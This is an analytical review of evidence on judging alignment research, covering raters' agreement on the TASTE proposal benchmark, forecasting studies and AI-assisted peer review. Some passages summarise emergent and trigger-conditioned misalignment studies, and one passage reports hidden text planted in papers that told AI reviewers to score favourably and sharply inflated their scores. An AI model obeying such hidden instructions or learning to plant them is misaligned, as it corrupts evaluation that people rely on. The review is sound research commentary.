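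The raters came from Constellation, a research centre, and MATS, a fellowship that places people with mentors in AI safety. They had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on three scales. The high-level score covered the problem, the research question and what the project would deliver, and the approach score covered the planned method. On the overall score, 1 meant typical language model output and 5 meant the standard of a full-time safety researcher. For each set of three proposals, raters also reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They first spent about six minutes alone on each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four more minutes and revised their scores.

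The high-level score comes close to measuring research taste as defined here. The approach score is a poor measure of error-catching, because a proposal has no data or conclusions to check. Raters also had instructions not to penalise faults that a team could easily fix, such as a badly chosen model or dataset. The study therefore measures taste almost entirely, along with some judgment of whether a plan would work.

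Raters were also supposed to focus on preferences "that an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". A rater who took this literally would have set aside even well-reasoned opinions if they were unpopular.

### How often they agreed

Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who had not heard the first researcher's conversation. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

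Discussion alone did not help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, where it reached 68%. It had been 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion, and averaging the two partners' first scores gave 57%, so talking seems to have helped in a way that pooling opinions does not. But the 68% comes from 58 comparisons, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from the mid-50s to 80%.

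For the final benchmark, the team kept pairs that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In many pairs the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had rated both. The team therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater. These scores favoured the same proposal as the original rater 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, according to Baig and colleagues' summary. It was about 70% on the pairs without any of the four most common proposals.

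The team selected cases in which somebody saw a large difference, and large differences are easier to agree about, so the rise from 53% to 77% does not mean that the researchers became better judges. Of the researchers' 1,071 overall scores, 776 were a 2 or a 3. A funder choosing between proposals in that range can't expect two raters like these to agree much more often than chance.

In a separate exercise, researchers compared the model's proposals with paraphrased human ones, without a discussion stage or confidence ratings. They preferred each kind about half the time. They agreed with one another only about 50% of the time, so Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise, and they suspect that putting both kinds into one style helped the model. If the human proposals were better, the raters did not notice. The team had also slipped two machine-written proposals into a real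 selection meeting for the fellowship in December 2025, where nobody recognised them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last.

### What they disagreed about

The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what could resolve each kind.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What could resolve it |
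|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Experimental results |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Perhaps nothing |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Careful reading |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Knowledge of the field |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
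| Doubt about how far the proposals answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other reasons | 19% | |

Misreadings, confusing text and unclear instructions account for 28% of the disagreements, and they have little to do with taste. Experience should help most directly with disagreements about earlier work, because someone who has followed a field for years has read more of it. It might also improve raters' expectations, if they find out how past experiments turned out. Earlier work and expectations together account for about a third of the disagreements.

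Two people who know the same facts and expect the same results may still disagree about how much weight to give each of a proposal's qualities. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as the simplest first step, while their partner disliked it for lacking novelty. Neither had made a mistake, and both kept their rankings. Another ten years in the field might only have made them more confident in those rankings.

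None of the causes in the table is error-catching in the strict sense, which is expected because the proposals had no results. The shares are rough because a model assigned each disagreement a single cause, based on a summary it had written.

### What the study leaves open about seniority

Baig and colleagues report how often each researcher agreed with the others, but do not relate this to years of experience. Before discussion, the ten researchers' agreement rates ranged from 45% to 61%. Each rate is based on 12 to 53 comparisons, and ten equally good raters would show about as wide a spread by chance, so the differences are not evidence that any of the ten was a better judge than the rest.

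The study does not report agreement separately for the high-level and approach scores, or how strongly the two correlated. Raters were told that the approach score typically correlates with the score for the research question, which makes a halo effect more likely. The team shares the ratings with AI safety researchers on request, so somebody could calculate the agreement and the correlation without collecting new data.

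The narrow range of experience would still be a problem. Four years may count as senior in such a young field, but we can't infer from the study how someone with fifteen would do. A narrow range also hides real effects, much as a study of people between 170 and 175 centimetres tall would find that height hardly matters in basketball.

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels (41%), another supplied 27, and four of the ten supplied none. The team kept only strongly confident preferences with large score gaps, so the labels come mostly from researchers who were sure of themselves and used the whole scale. If confidence grew with experience, the benchmark would lean towards senior researchers' taste.

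The researchers could also agree and be wrong, as Kuhn's electricians were about the chaff. Nobody has carried out the 50 proposals, so we don't know whether anyone would have learned more from the ones the researchers preferred.

### How the models compared

Baig and colleagues asked 19 AI models to predict which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred. Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst with 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. Nobody seems to have published scores for models released since the study came out in August 2026.

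Part of the difficulty was that models gave proposals credit for answering the question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 31% of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs in which they answered different questions. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

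The team also asked these five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was newer. The table gives the range of correlations across the models.

| Model's view of | With the model's own preference | With the researchers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

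The models preferred the ideas they judged important, but those judgments predicted the researchers' preferences poorly. The models' judgments of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences much better, though the models hardly used them when choosing. The obvious explanation is that the models are bad at judging importance, but it may instead be that the researchers were not choosing mainly by importance. Their instructions were to penalise ideas already published in a widely read paper, and the lowest score was described as a typical language model idea. Both would push raters towards novelty. The researchers never scored importance by itself, so the data can't separate the two explanations. If the second is right, a company that trained an AI system on these labels would get more novel proposals but not necessarily more useful ones.

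Some readers objected to the conclusion that models do worse than human researchers, because the researchers had talked to a partner before settling on their preferences and the models had not. The researchers agreed better than chance only after talking. The team replied that a reasoning model should be able to find a better use for its thinking time than imitating a discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The discussions also matter when judging the effect of seniority, because the 77% doesn't measure what one expert can do alone. Another reader thought that about ten minutes per proposal was too little for people, and that the models, which wrote little and could not search the web, also had no real chance to form a considered opinion.

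A third objection was that Anthropic could use the benchmark to train general research taste, which would speed up AI development as well as safety work. The team answered that it is unclear how well taste transfers from one kind of hard-to-check research to another. They suggested that models would already be much stronger if it transferred easily.

### Credentials and taste

The fellowship that supplied some of the raters has a little evidence on whether credentials correlate with taste. Applicants for the summer 2026 cohort could take a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the test scores of 393 applicants with a composite score that a language model gave their applications. Half of the composite was for research skills, and this part counted for more if an applicant's experience was directly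 relevant. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.03.

In this group, applicants' records on paper barely predicted their performance on the taste test. The test's two parts overlapped so much that MATS (2026) recommends dropping one, so the test measures something consistently and pure noise does not explain the result. A more serious problem is that only applicants with fairly high composite scores reached this stage, which would weaken any correlation.

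It is also uncertain whether the test measures taste. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in its top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier, but they apparently knew the results and may have followed them. The 24 applicants whom the organisers caught misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 on the test, almost the same as the top tier.

Applications did not predict mentors' later opinions well either. In three earlier cohorts, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' evaluations of their fellows. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. The mentors' four ratings mostly rose and fell together, which MATS attributes to a halo effect. The ratings would therefore be little help in telling whether a fellow was rigorous but had poor taste, or the reverse, even if the mentor had worked with them for months.

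Senior researchers in other areas of AI may also be able to judge alignment research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Most were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety such as scalable oversight, which means supervising systems on tasks that people struggle to check. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with difficult machine learning concepts. An eminent machine learning professor might therefore catch errors that a safety researcher would miss, but lack the background to say which safety questions matter. However, the survey asked about familiarity rather than skill and included only about ten safety researchers.

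### Predicting the results of alignment experiments

Predictions can show who is right in a way that agreement can't. A well-known case is emergent misalignment, which Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them to the user. The model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for example by giving malicious advice or praising Nazis. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to predict the outcome. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that the people in this "little survey" did not expect the result, and that no theory Evans knows of had predicted it.

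The effect was real. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports, and found the effect in all nine models they tried. The original estimate of its size is more doubtful. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the first study's 20% rate came from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. A researcher who expected a small effect at most would not have been far wrong. The original team also ran its survey because it already found the result surprising, so the survey is weak evidence of how well researchers predict ordinary results.

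*on emergent misalignment*, a commentary on the reactions, describes people on Twitter claiming that everybody had expected this, and Evans answering them with the survey. Someone who misremembers what they expected can't learn from having been wrong. A senior researcher who didn't write down their predictions may therefore have learned very little from dozens of surprises like this one.

Researchers are also bad at predicting less dramatic results. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), experts in language processing predicted which idea in each of 45 pairs would work better. Alignment was one of five topics, and five researchers with a relevant background judged each topic's pairs. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Each researcher gave only about nine answers, too few to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one, let alone to compare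 seniors with juniors. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers predicted the results of six AI safety experiments poorly, even though they included the people running the experiments.

The forecasts in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) look more accurate. Twelve of its coauthors estimated the chance that AI agents would write a paper good enough to satisfy the researchers who had originally worked on the question. Seven put it at 30% or lower, and both of the agents' papers failed. But with only two papers, low forecasts would have looked accurate whatever the reasons behind them.

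### Whether anyone can tell good alignment research from bad

Researchers disagree about whether alignment work can be evaluated at all, and their positions have different consequences for senior raters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by the tools available for checking it. Some research aims to improve a number, as in the weak-to-strong project. Some is like ordinary science, where people argue about what an experiment means but can run another one. Neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, so people can only think and argue about it. Relativity took a great deal of conceptual thought but is not conceptual research in this sense, because experiments could test it.

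Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating sciences like biology and physics. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future. Some alignment work is of this kind, such as describing how an AI system might become dangerous or planning how to make one safe. On this view, senior raters deserve more trust when they judge experiments than when they judge work on threats and strategy. Carlsmith also points out that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good, so it is hard to say who the top experts are.

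*TASTE* makes the optimistic half harder to accept, because every proposal in it was for an empirical project and the researchers still barely agreed. They may have disagreed because they had to judge the proposals before there were any results. At that stage, a rater can rely only on thought and argument, so choosing between empirical projects is largely a conceptual task by Carlsmith's own definition. An experiment that is hard to evaluate as a proposal can be easy to evaluate once somebody has run it, though whether it was worth running may remain a conceptual question.

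Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued that evaluating research is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, similarly argued in 2022 that checking is much easier than producing in almost every area of research and development. If they are right, raters can judge work they could not have done themselves, and the shortage of senior people matters less.

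Evaluating research clearly takes less effort than doing it, since reviewing a paper takes hours and writing one takes months. But the *BMJ*'s reviewers still missed about seven in ten of the major errors planted in the first test paper. This is consistent with Leike and Christiano's claim, which is only that evaluating research is easier than doing it. But a company that uses ratings as a reward signal needs them to be accurate, and evaluation can be very hard even if it is easier than research.

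John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that if an AI system says a paper is missing an important idea, a person can usually check whether it is right, but if it says nothing is missing, the person can't check. Evaluation is therefore easy when somebody has already raised the objection, and much harder when nobody has thought of it.

Wentworth gives the example of two conflicting figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and conclude that biology is complicated. Wentworth argues that one of the measurements rests on a false assumption about what it measures, since the chemical may leave the gap between the cells well before they reabsorb it. Carlsmith replied that an experiment could test this idea once somebody had suggested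 it. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that senior raters would be most valuable for raising objections, since juniors can often check them. But people may not get better at raising objections with experience, and the medical studies are not encouraging.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, is the most pessimistic. In 2022 he wrote that AI safety was making no real progress and would not be able to recognise it if it happened. He also doubted that people who had succeeded in fields with quick feedback would do as well without it. If he is right, senior researchers owe their standing to something other than good judgment, and bringing in eminent outsiders would not solve the problem.

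One of Carlsmith's critics describes how this could happen. In the sciences, people with good judgment often see the answer early, then collect evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Without such evidence, nobody can show that someone is a poor thinker, so poor thinkers may get promoted and hire others like them. Senior raters might then be worse than newcomers, while agreeing with one another more. There is no direct evidence that this has happened in alignment. The argument also creates a problem for anyone who uses it. If the field can't recognise good work, outsiders have no way to check Yudkowsky's opinion that there has been none.

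### Whether experience has anything to teach

These worries suggest a simple argument against relying on seniority. People's judgment improves only if they find out whether they were right, and alignment researchers never do, because the systems they worry about most do not exist yet. So someone with ten years in the field should be no better at judging its research than someone with one.

The second step goes too far, because many questions in alignment do get answers. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, found what training on insecure code does. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) contains more than 5,000 questions about what kinds of misbehaviour particular training data will produce. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) scored attempts to fix ten known failures and compared AI systems with 28 people who had published on those failures. It also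 warns that such scores are only proxies for how a model will behave in use. The unsettled question is mostly whether success on today's models will matter for more capable ones, and predicting that is a large part of judging importance.

The first step is also too strong. A researcher can learn what others have already tried without finding out whether any of it will prevent a disaster. Knowing what had been tried would have resolved some of the disagreements in *TASTE*, though only about one in eleven.

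The argument also implies that seniority should help in fields such as medicine, where it eventually becomes clear which findings were right, but the studies of medical reviewers found no such benefit. A lack of settled outcomes therefore can't be the whole explanation. If seniority doesn't help because reviewers seldom learn how the work they rated turned out, alignment has no special disadvantage, and it may even have an advantage, because many of its experiments take days while a medical trial takes years.

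Long experience in alignment probably adds knowledge of earlier work. Whether it also improves judgments of feasibility or importance is unknown, because nobody seems to have compared senior and junior alignment researchers on either. Comparing their predictions would take little effort. Researchers could write down their forecasts before each experiment, and someone could check whether accuracy rises with years in the field. Reliably distinguishing a person who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing takes about 200 yes-or-no questions. *Alignment Forecasting* alone has many times that number.

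## How well AI raters catch errors and judge importance

An AI rater (an AI system that scores or criticises research by itself) doesn't have to be very good to be useful. Human reviewers miss most planted errors, and the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study barely agreed about proposals at first. The best AI raters now seem to catch more errors than a typical human reviewer. Their judgement of importance is harder to assess, because most tests of taste measure something narrower.

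### An AI review for every paper

The AI conference AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labelled, contained no scores or recommendations, and did not replace any human reviewer. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them all in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper.

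Simply asking a model for a review gives poor results, so the organisers divided the work into stages. The first examined the problem the paper addresses, the gap in earlier work that the authors claim to fill, and whether the evidence supports the main contribution. The next four examined presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to test calculations in the evaluations and correctness stages, and search the web for related work in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. This seems to have prevented invented references, a common fault of language models. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 references, the organisers found only one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong conference or journal.

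Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, some written by people and some by the AI system. They rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. The table compares the average answers.

| Statement about the review | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 better |
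| It raised points I had not considered | 0.61 better |
| It gave useful suggestions on presentation | 0.54 better |
| It gave useful suggestions on research design | 0.49 better |
| It was thorough | 0.48 better |
| It overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| It made technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and nobody checked whether the technical errors were real. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps because the AI reviews couldn't recommend rejection. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper, so most of the errors it found were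 either too small to affect the verdict or already in the human reviews.

The organisers also received 320 usable written comments. The most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviews misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Other complaints were that the reviews dwelt on minor issues, ran too long and misread things. One author thought the review raised almost every necessary concern, but listed them like a checklist, with little indication of which mattered most.

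The ratings do not confirm the complaint about significance. The questionnaire included a question on whether a review accurately conveyed the paper's significance and impact, and this was not among the three criteria on which the AI reviews did worse. Dissatisfied people are more likely to write comments, so the complaint may come from a minority.

### Why a planted "significance" flaw doesn't test taste

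Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted flaws. They had a newer model, GPT-5.4, alter passages in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 flawed versions. The flaws were of five kinds, one for each stage of the review. Another model then judged whether each review explicitly identified the planted flaw. Two people inspected a sample of 35 flaws and decided whether a reviewer ought to raise them.

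| Kind of flaw | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Accepted as real flaws by both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |

A planted significance flaw is still an error in the text, so the gap between 76% for correctness and 45% for significance may not reflect good error-catching and poor taste. For instance, the altered passage might exaggerate how far a method improves on earlier work. A rater can catch that by looking up the earlier work, without judging whether the problem was worth solving. A rater with excellent taste who explained convincingly that the question was pointless would get no credit, because nobody had planted that flaw.

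Many of the significance flaws may not have been real flaws. The two people inspected seven of them and agreed that only three were real. If that proportion held for all 154, a rater that reported every real significance flaw and ignored the rest would score 43%, about what the system scored. The sample is so small that the true proportion could be anywhere from about 15% to 75%. Still, people accepted significance and presentation flaws least often, and the system also found those two kinds least often.

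The significance stage found 53% of the significance flaws, but the final reviews included only 45%. The model may have left some out because it judged them too minor, and in some cases it may have been right.

Story flaws are closer to framing, since they concern whether the problem is well set up and whether the evidence bears on it. The system found two thirds of them, nearly twice as many as a single prompt did, which is some evidence that models are good at more than technical detail. But story flaws are also alterations to a paper that originally made sense, so finding one is easier than noticing that a coherent paper addresses the wrong question.

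No human reviewers took this test, so we can't tell whether people would score below 76%. The test also doesn't count false alarms, which gives an advantage to long reviews that criticize everything. Its method resembles that of FLAWS, a 2025 benchmark that Biswas and colleagues describe as covering only technical errors and requiring answers in a fixed format. A test like FLAWS measures whether a model can find an error when asked to look for one, while a full review also depends on whether the model thinks the error is worth mentioning.

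### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested AI raters on both in *Beyond Imitation*. For the planted errors, a model mapped each of 257 papers as a network linking the main claims to evidence, methods and lesser claims. The team then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claims, assuming that the closest were the most serious.

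The study's own system, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, reads a paper three times, once to outline it, once to take detailed notes, and once to write the review. With four attempts at each paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Both it and the other systems caught fewer of the contradictions further from the main claims.

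The same system did much worse on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors. It raised the exact problem the authors had cited in 16% of cases, and a similar problem in 26%. The difference has several possible causes. People who checked 50 of the planted contradictions thought that a third of them did not fit the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to spot. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and theoretical physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning. The authors' reasons were also sometimes vague. For one paper, the only reason given was that Lemma 9 was flawed, and a review that had questioned the proof of Lemma 9 got no credit under the strict marking.

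The error in a withdrawn paper also got past its own authors, who would have spotted a contradiction planted in their main claim at once. Current models are far better at mathematics than Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so the figures for withdrawn papers are probably out of date. But a high score on planted errors still doesn't measure the share of real errors a rater would find.

*PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) collected every flaw that any human or AI review had raised in 600 papers from three machine learning conferences, instead of planting errors. A model checked each flaw against the paper, merged duplicates, and labelled the remaining flaws critical or minor. The team could then calculate what share of the known flaws each review had caught.

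The best of five AI systems, Reviewer2, caught 64% of the critical flaws, while the average human review caught 31%. A second system caught 35%, and the other three caught 20% to 25%. On a subset of 60 papers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 69% with a single prompt, so an ordinary recent model may do as well as a specialised system built a year or two earlier.

These figures probably exaggerate the AI advantage, because each reviewer's own findings go into the pool. Suppose earlier reviews had raised four critical flaws in a paper, and one human reviewer had found three of them, or 75%. If an AI system then raises six new ones, the pool grows to ten and the human reviewer's score drops to 30%. The model that checked the flaws also tended not to reject vague ones, which helps a system that makes many general complaints.

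Human reviewers also work in groups. Of the flaws that people found, 84% were raised by only one reviewer, so the reviewers of a paper overlap very little and together cover far more than 31%. For a conference, the fair comparison is between an additional AI review and an additional human review, and the best AI systems seem to add more.

The rate of false alarms varied widely between systems. At least 4% of the flaws that Reviewer2 raised were invalid, compared with at least 16% for another system, CycleReviewer. In a trial of Teo and colleagues' system, researchers who submitted their own manuscripts agreed with 92% of the strengths it listed but only 68% of the weaknesses. Authors are not neutral about weaknesses in their own work, so more than 68% of those listed may have been valid.

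AI raters can also be fooled in ways that people can't. Teo and colleagues added text to 50 rejected papers, hidden from human readers, telling AI reviewers to be favourable. The text strongly influenced every system they tested. Judging by the reviews, one system's average score rose from 6.9 to 9.3 out of 10. Teo and colleagues' own system detected the hidden text in only eight papers. If a company used such a rater's scores as a reward signal, the AI system in training might learn to write such text even if no one intended it to.

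### What AI reviews pay attention to

Other studies compare the topics covered in AI and human reviews. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) took nearly 700 papers that ICLR had rejected, listed the strengths and weaknesses behind each decision, and had eight language models review the same papers. Another model labelled every point by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by the quality it concerned, such as validity, novelty, clarity or impact.

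All eight models concentrated on technical validity. They often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised it, whereas human reviewers did both. The models also listed a similar number of points for every paper, with roughly as many strengths as weaknesses. Human reviewers varied much more, presumably because some papers have more wrong with them than others.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Teo and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer ones. They measured how far each model's distribution of criticisms differed from the human one using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the qualities that reviews criticised, GPT-4o mini, one of the original eight, scored 0.44. GPT-5.1 was no better at 0.49, and still favoured validity over novelty, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.09. So the neglect of novelty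 persisted in OpenAI's models after others had largely lost it.

A model can focus on the same aspects of papers as human reviewers without judging them as well. For example, a model that called a random third of papers unoriginal might produce a distribution of criticisms very similar to that of human reviewers. Shin and colleagues did not check whether the models' points were correct. A model that rarely comments on novelty but is right when it does would be more useful than one that comments on it constantly.

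Loc and colleagues tried to check comments about novelty against earlier papers. One system, SEA, scored higher than human reviewers, but mainly because it called the work novel in 83% of its comments, compared with 62% for people. A claim that work is new looks well supported whenever a search finds no close match, while a claim that it isn't new needs a specific earlier paper. The searches also found enough evidence to judge only 17% of the comments, so the results are weak evidence of who judges novelty best. They show that AI systems differ, though. DeepReview, the only one of the five that searched the literature before writing, called the work novel in only 41% of its comments.

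Loc and colleagues also measured whether reviews put critical flaws before minor ones, which seems relevant to the complaint that AI reviews overemphasise small points. A review that alternated minor, critical, minor, critical would score 0.86, and one with all the critical flaws first would score 1. Every system averaged about 0.97, and so did people. But the measure depends only on order, so a review with one critical flaw followed by thirty minor ones gets a perfect score, even though its reader may lose sight of the critical one. Experts also agreed only moderately with the model about which flaws were critical. Human raters have the same difficulty deciding how serious a flaw is.

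The AI reviews in *PRISM* hardly differed between good and bad papers, which is the study's clearest sign of weak judgment. Human reviewers found more of the critical flaws in papers that the conferences later rejected than in papers they accepted, while none of the five AI systems did. But this comparison favours people, because the human reviews helped decide which papers were rejected. Teo and colleagues' system did better on a similar test. The overall scores implied by its reviews correlated with human reviewers' scores at 0.43 to 0.59, depending on the conference. For a simpler system, LLM-Review, the correlation at ICLR was zero.

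### Tests of taste

Researchers have measured or trained taste in AI systems against the same three standards used to study it in people: experimental results, later influence, and agreement with peers.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* tests whether models can predict experimental results. A model reads a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and two ideas for reaching it, then predicts which will score higher. For example, the ideas might be two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), and the model predicts which succeeds more often. The paper's hypothesis is that models can learn to do this better than experts because they can learn from far more papers and results than anyone could read. They may not need to be very good to do so, since the experts did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast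 Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collects pairs of ideas for the same prediction task from public leaderboards and trains small models of 8 billion parameters on them.

Labels like these are easy to obtain and don't depend on anyone's opinion. But the goal is fixed in advance, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the benchmark measures anything worthwhile. It could learn to predict which of two deception probes will detect instructed lying more accurately without learning anything about whether instructed lying matters. This skill is useful for choosing methods, but it is only a small part of research taste.

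*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* measures taste by later influence. Its judge model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and learns to predict which has more citations relative to similar papers. The judge then serves as the reward model for a second model, which proposes research ideas. Citations do depend on whether other researchers found the work worth mentioning. But an abstract usually reports the study's results, so the judge may learn to recognise successful results instead of promising questions. The new ideas it scores have no results yet, and nothing in its training shows that it can judge them well.

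*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026) uses agreement with peers as its standard. Claude Opus 4.8 split four recent alignment papers into separate findings and hid all but the main finding of each. Seven models, including Opus 4.8, then read what was left and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. Opus 4.8 also counted how many of the hidden experiments each model had proposed, with strict instructions to accept a proposal only if it was essentially the same experiment. It could have favoured its own proposals, but they did not score especially high.

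The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Between them, the models proposed all eight hidden experiments from a paper on teaching models values through a written specification, but only two of seven from a paper called *Conditional Misalignment*. Its main finding was that models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish seem fine in standard tests but misbehave when a prompt mentions fish or the sea. The models suggested obvious extensions, such as varying the proportion of poisonous recipes. None suggested testing inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to behave badly during training so that the bad behaviour does not carry over to normal use. The hidden experiments showed that some prompts still trigger the bad behaviour after this technique is used.

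A researcher who thought of that connection would deserve credit, but failing to think of it isn't clear evidence of bad taste. One model proposed reversing the dataset so that only the fish recipes were safe. Another proposed asking someone who had not seen the training data to find the trigger. Both are sensible experiments, but neither counted because the paper's researchers had done something else. The test treats one team's choices as the right answer, although several sets of experiments could have made a good paper.

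The ranking of models is also odd, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored as well as or better than the larger Fable 5 on all four papers. GPT-5.5 did best overall. Each model made only four attempts per paper, so most of these differences could be noise. The original post also claimed that two older models had memorised one of the papers, until a commenter pointed out that one of those models came out before the paper. The same commenter thought memorisation was probably not a problem, and worried more about the small number of papers and whether the models would have done better with different prompts.

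Baig and colleagues' benchmark also measures agreement with peers. On that measure, the best model chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers. These percentages aren't comparable with those for planted flaws, because a rater that guesses will be right on half of pairs but will find almost no planted flaws. A score of 60% on pairs is therefore much weaker than 60% on flaws.

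### What the models lack and what they were not given

A model may do badly on these tests because it lacks judgment, or because nobody gave it what a human rater would have had.

Some systems did not read the whole paper. LLM-Review cut papers so short that its model read about 6,500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each review, while the main part of Teo and colleagues' system read more than 120,000 over three passes. When Teo and colleagues gave LLM-Review the full text and replaced its OpenAI model with Claude Sonnet 4, it caught many more contradictions. They credit the new model, but since they changed both at once, some of the improvement may have come from the full text.

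More time to reason helped Fable 5 on Baig and colleagues' benchmark, but for judgments of novelty, a literature search makes the most difference. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around GPT-4.1 that collects the papers a submission cites, searches for others its authors may have missed, picks the 20 most relevant, and compares each claimed contribution with them. On 182 ICLR submissions, the system agreed with human reviewers about novelty 75% of the time. Two human reviewers agreed with each other 63% of the time, and two earlier AI systems agreed with people about half the time.

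Given the right papers, an older model can judge novelty about as well as people do, at least by people's own standard. The agreement figure is probably too high, because the team designed the system's instructions after studying the same 182 papers, and GPT-4.1 also decided whether the verdicts agreed. When the system differed from people, it was usually too generous. One of the weaker systems, DeepReviewer, also searched the literature, so it apparently matters how closely a system compares the papers it finds.

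The AAAI reviewer could search the web too, and people still complained about its judgments of novelty. But its instructions limited it to published papers and excluded preprints, where most AI research first appears. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, and the conference reviewed papers from August 2025. The model could easily have missed most of the work from the year before, which a reviewer needs to know to judge whether an idea is new.

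Novelty is only one part of importance, and the information models need to judge the other parts may be harder to supply. A search won't find failed attempts that nobody published, or what specialists say to each other about a fashionable topic. A company could give its models records of its internal discussions and failed experiments, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether that improves their taste.

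Extra information did not always help. After the models had failed to connect the poisonous recipes with inoculation prompting, the team told three of them about one of the hidden inoculation findings and asked for the rest. These models proposed repeating that experiment on another dataset in about one attempt in four, but in 35 attempts none proposed either of the two deepest experiments. They had the key idea but could not develop it as the researchers had, although the strict marking may again have left good alternatives uncredited.

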